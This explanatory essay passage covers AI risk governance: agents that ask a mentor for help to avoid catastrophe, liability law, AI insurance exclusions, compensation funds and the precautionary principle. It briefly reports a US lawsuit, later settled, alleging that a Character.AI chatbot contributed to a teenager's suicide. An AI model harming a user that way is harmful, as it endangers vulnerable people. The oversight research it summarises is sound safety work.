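Small risks compound quickly over many steps. An agent with a 99.99% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 steps. The agent never sees the payoffs, so it can learn only from the mentor's answers. Its regret is the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe minus its own. The aim is for regret to approach zero over time while the agent asks the mentor about a shrinking share of situations.

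The main assumption, local generalization, is that advice about one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. If the mentor's advice is m(x) in situation x and m(x′) in situation x′, then for some fixed number L,

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance between x and x′

This is not enough by itself. The researchers prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. They divide the possible situations into so many small regions that the agent can't ask about most of them, and advice about one region doesn't help in another. The agent has to guess in the rest, and its wrong guesses accumulate.

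The positive result needs a second assumption, that the mentor follows a rule from a known family that is simple enough to learn. The family must either have a finite Littlestone dimension, or have a finite VC dimension and face situations that are not too concentrated on a few hard cases. Both dimensions measure how complicated a family of rules is. The algorithm gives each candidate rule a weight and lowers the weights of rules that disagree with the mentor. It occasionally asks the mentor what to do at random, and it also asks whenever no earlier situation in which the mentor chose its planned action is close enough to the current one. The weights make mistakes rare, and the distance test limits how bad each can be. Both regret and the share of situations in which the algorithm asks for help then approach zero.

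Regret and the rate of questions may approach zero extremely slowly. If n numbers describe each situation, the bound on regret shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+1)), where T is the number of steps. With ten numbers, halving the bound takes about two million times as many steps. The corresponding bound on questions would allow the agent to ask in about 72% of its first million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. These are worst-case limits, and a real agent might do much better, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will soon need little supervision.

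*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also do their jobs well. In its example, an agent faces two untried actions, one leading to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. Without help, the agent can't know which is which. Under similar assumptions, an agent with a mentor can come to perform nearly as well as the mentor while asking for help less and less often.

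Both guarantees are relative to the mentor, so they don't help with a danger that the mentor can't recognize. Suppose an agent had learned to prescribe from a good doctor in 2000. It would have prescribed Vioxx when the doctor did, so its regret would have been zero, but its patients would have had just as many heart attacks as the doctor's. When a harm is concealed, the situation looks familiar to the agent, so it doesn't ask the mentor. Both papers list discriminatory sentencing among the irreparable errors they hope to prevent, but a judge who advises on one case at a time may not see discrimination either.

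The 2024 paper acknowledges this dependence. For any high-stakes use, it recommends a mentor who is almost always safe, and it suggests that if no such mentor exists, it may be better not to use AI there at all.

### Why liability misses some harms

Liability law can discourage harms that nobody has specifically foreseen. A company that expects to pay for whatever damage it causes has a reason to look for dangers that no regulator has listed.

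Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compared liability with safety rules set in advance. Liability works better when companies know more about their risks than regulators do, and it costs little to run when nothing goes wrong. Regulation works better when those who cause harm could not pay for all of it or would probably not be sued. Shavell explains that they may not be sued if the harm is spread over many victims, takes years to appear, or is hard to trace to whoever caused it, and these conditions apply to many AI harms.

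Suppose a $2 million safety test would prevent $10 million of harm. If victims would recover only a tenth of their losses, the test would save the company just $1 million in damages, so the company will skip it. Courts could restore the incentive by multiplying damages by ten, but a company can't pay more than it has. A start-up worth $100 million has the same financial reason to prevent a $1 billion harm as a $100 million one.

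Statistical harms cause a further problem, because civil courts usually ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused this particular claimant's injury. If a product multiplies a risk by RR, the share of cases among its users that it caused is roughly

(RR − 1) / RR

If a product raises a risk by half, it caused a third of its users' cases. A court that applied the standard strictly to this figure would reject every claim. If the product triples the risk, it caused two-thirds of the cases, and the company would pay for all of them, including those the product didn't cause. In the clinical trial that ended Vioxx's sales, the share was 46%, just below the 50% threshold.

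Courts and companies have found ways to compensate people when causation is hard to prove. Merck agreed in 2007 to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the Vioxx lawsuits, without admitting fault. When women harmed by DES could not tell which company had made the pills their mothers took, California's Supreme Court ruled in 1980 that manufacturers could be held liable in proportion to their market share. A similar rule might suit people who have used several companies' chatbots. But the Vioxx and DES claimants knew they were ill and had a product to suspect, which is often not true of people harmed slowly or diffusely.

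Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, concluded that neither liability nor regulation reduces risk enough by itself and that using both is generally better. Regulation sets a minimum level of precaution for companies that expect to escape liability, and the threat of a lawsuit gives other companies a reason to exceed it.

### AI liability law in late 2026

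The European Union has let consumers claim compensation for defective products since 1985 and updated the rules in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. The new directive explicitly covers software, including AI, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for injuries, even when it is not at fault, but will not be liable for money the agent loses.

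Some of the directive's provisions suit hidden harms. A court may presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, if technical complexity makes either too hard for the victim to prove. Claims normally expire ten years after the product goes on sale, but victims have up to 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. Many of the DES daughters would have missed the shorter deadline. But the directive doesn't count discrimination or purely financial loss as damage, so it would not help applicants rejected by a biased hiring tool or tenants who paid inflated rents.

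A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue companies that were at fault, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. Recent incidents with AI agents have revived the debate. Jahangir (2026) interviewed the Italian MEP Brando Benifei about the gaps the withdrawal left in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Parliament's centrist parties disagree about whether to bring such rules back.

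In the US, people who sue over AI have relied mostly on ordinary state law. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother proceed with product liability claims against Character.AI over her son's suicide. The company and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbot had caused the death.

### Insurers and identical claims

Insurance can pay victims whom a company could not afford to compensate, and an insurer may demand safety measures before providing cover. But insurers use past losses to set prices, and they rely on claims being mostly independent of one another.

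Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about ten a year, and it would get more than 20 in a year less than once every 500 years. Now suppose all the businesses use the same AI model, and each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a single flaw in the model causes a claim at every business. The average is still ten claims a year, but the insurer would pay nothing in most years and $10 billion in a year when the flaw causes claims.

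*Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes a problem for insurers, using the example of a faulty inspection system that approves an entire production run and causes thousands of identical claims. Until recently, most business policies neither included nor excluded AI, which lawyers call "silent AI". In January 2026 the organization that drafts standard US policy wording introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three of them. The broadest removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to injuries and damage from a company's products and finished work.

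It is not yet clear how many policies contain these exclusions. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that most insurers' policies still didn't mention AI. By November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) described exclusions spreading through general and professional liability policies. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty", according to *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026). Marsh sells insurance to the businesses that would lose cover, but the concern is reasonable, since it may be hard to tell whether an injury arose out of AI when an employee used a chatbot for part of the work.

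Insurance exclusions give a wealthy company more reason to be careful, because it must pay for its own mistakes, but victims of a small company may go unpaid. Lyons compares the situation with hacking 20 years ago, when insurers first excluded the risk and then sold separate policies for it. AI may follow the same path, but insurers have no claims to base a price on when nobody has recognized the harm.

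### Compensation funds

A compensation fund pays victims without requiring them to prove that anyone was at fault. The US set one up for childhood vaccines in the 1980s and pays for it with a small tax on each dose. The program presumes that the vaccine caused any listed injury that begins within a set time after vaccination.

An earlier vaccination campaign shows why governments sometimes accept these drawbacks. In 1976 the US vaccinated 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, report that paralysis from Guillain–Barré syndrome affected 1 in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than 1 in a million others. A trial would have needed hundreds of thousands of volunteers to detect the difference. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed, and the government paid $83 million in compensation.

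A fund for AI could handle uncertain causes better than a court that must choose between full payment and none. If a system had raised the risk of an illness by half, the fund could pay each user who fell ill a third of their loss. It would still need records of who used the system and who fell ill. Financing the fund with a flat tax on AI use would do little to encourage safety, because careful and careless developers would pay the same rate. No such fund seems to exist yet.

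### Precaution and its costs

These measures don't settle whether a regulator should restrict a system without proof that it does harm. The precautionary principle holds that a lack of proof is not a sufficient reason to wait. The 1992 Rio Declaration applies this principle to threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage and calls for cost-effective measures. Stronger versions of the principle require a product's supporters to show that it is safe.

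The case for precaution follows from the exposure arithmetic, since a regulator who waits for proof of a delayed harm may be waiting while the number of people exposed doubles several times. The blocking rule for single actions also works for whole systems. Let q be the probability that a system causes a delayed harm, H the harm that a restriction would prevent if so, and B the benefit lost because of the restriction. Restricting the system is worthwhile if

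q > B / H

If limiting a system's use for one year would cost $50 million in lost benefits and might prevent $2 billion of harm, the limit is worthwhile when the probability of preventing that harm exceeds 2.5%. This assumes that the year will be enough to find out whether the system is harmful. If nobody studies the system's users during that time, the regulator will face the same choice when the year ends.

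The weak point is q, which nobody can calculate for an unidentified danger. Experience with similar products can give a rough figure. For example, about a third of new US drugs later had a safety event. AI doesn't yet have a comparable record.

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that the strong version of the precautionary principle gives no guidance, because inaction carries risks too. If a regulator must avoid every step that might cause harm, it can neither approve a new medicine nor refuse it. Sunstein thinks the principle seems workable only because people notice some risks and overlook others. In particular, they mind losing what they have more than missing out on a benefit they never had.

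Medical AI shows how large a missed benefit can be. Judging by the trials that Zhou cites, a regulator who banned colonoscopy software to protect doctors' skills would leave adenomas undetected in about 8 of every 100 patients. Lost benefits can be as invisible as statistical harms because, in both cases, nobody can identify the people affected. Sunstein's argument refutes the strong version of the principle but not the inequality above, which counts the benefits.

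Precaution can also create new dangers. For example, US limits on blood donors who might have been exposed to mad cow disease in Europe cut the blood supply by 6 to 8% (Wiener, 2014, in *Risk Policy*). Wiener and colleagues compared how American and European regulators treated a sample drawn from 2,878 risks and found no significant overall difference in caution. Each side was strict about some risks and relaxed about others.

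### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Critics often say that precaution leads governments to regulate dangers that don't exist. In a chapter of the EEA's 2013 report, Hansen and Tickner tested this by collecting 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. They counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if a government had acted and scientists were later highly confident that the suspected risk was not real.

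| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 |
| Evidence still uncertain ("the jury is still out") | 32 |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 |
| Critics had defined the risk too narrowly | 7 |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 |

The four false alarms were the swine flu vaccination campaign, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, US reluctance to allow food irradiation, and a decision to plant extra maize in 1971 for fear of a crop disease. Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced.

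The count shows that critics' lists of false alarms are unreliable, since nearly a third of the cases were real dangers, including acid rain and damage to the ozone layer. But the cases came from those lists, not from a random sample of regulations, so the count doesn't show that only 4 in 88 precautions are mistaken. The number of false alarms would rise from 4 to 36 if all 32 uncertain cases turned out to be harmless and governments had regulated them all. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently.

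The Scientific Alliance, a British group critical of environmental campaigners, attacked the classification in an article published by Cambridge Network. It argued that the definition of a false alarm was too narrow and that the uncertain category was too broad, since it included genetically modified crops and mobile phones. Both objections have some merit, because proof that a product is harmless may never arrive. The Alliance also wrongly complained that the EEA had treated the evidence on the MMR vaccine and autism as uncertain. Hansen and Tickner listed MMR as an alarm that led to no regulation, and noted that large studies had found no link. But their definition does leave out the damage an alarm can do without leading to regulation. Health authorities kept recommending the vaccine, but fewer British parents had their children vaccinated.

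The four genuine false alarms also differed in how long they lasted. The swine flu campaign ended within a year, but US regulators withdrew permission for irradiated canned bacon in 1968 and didn't allow irradiated spices until 1983. Hansen and Tickner recommend building re-evaluation into such decisions. If an AI system's harm is suspected to take a year to appear, a regulator could set the restriction to expire after 18 months unless the first users' results justified renewing it.
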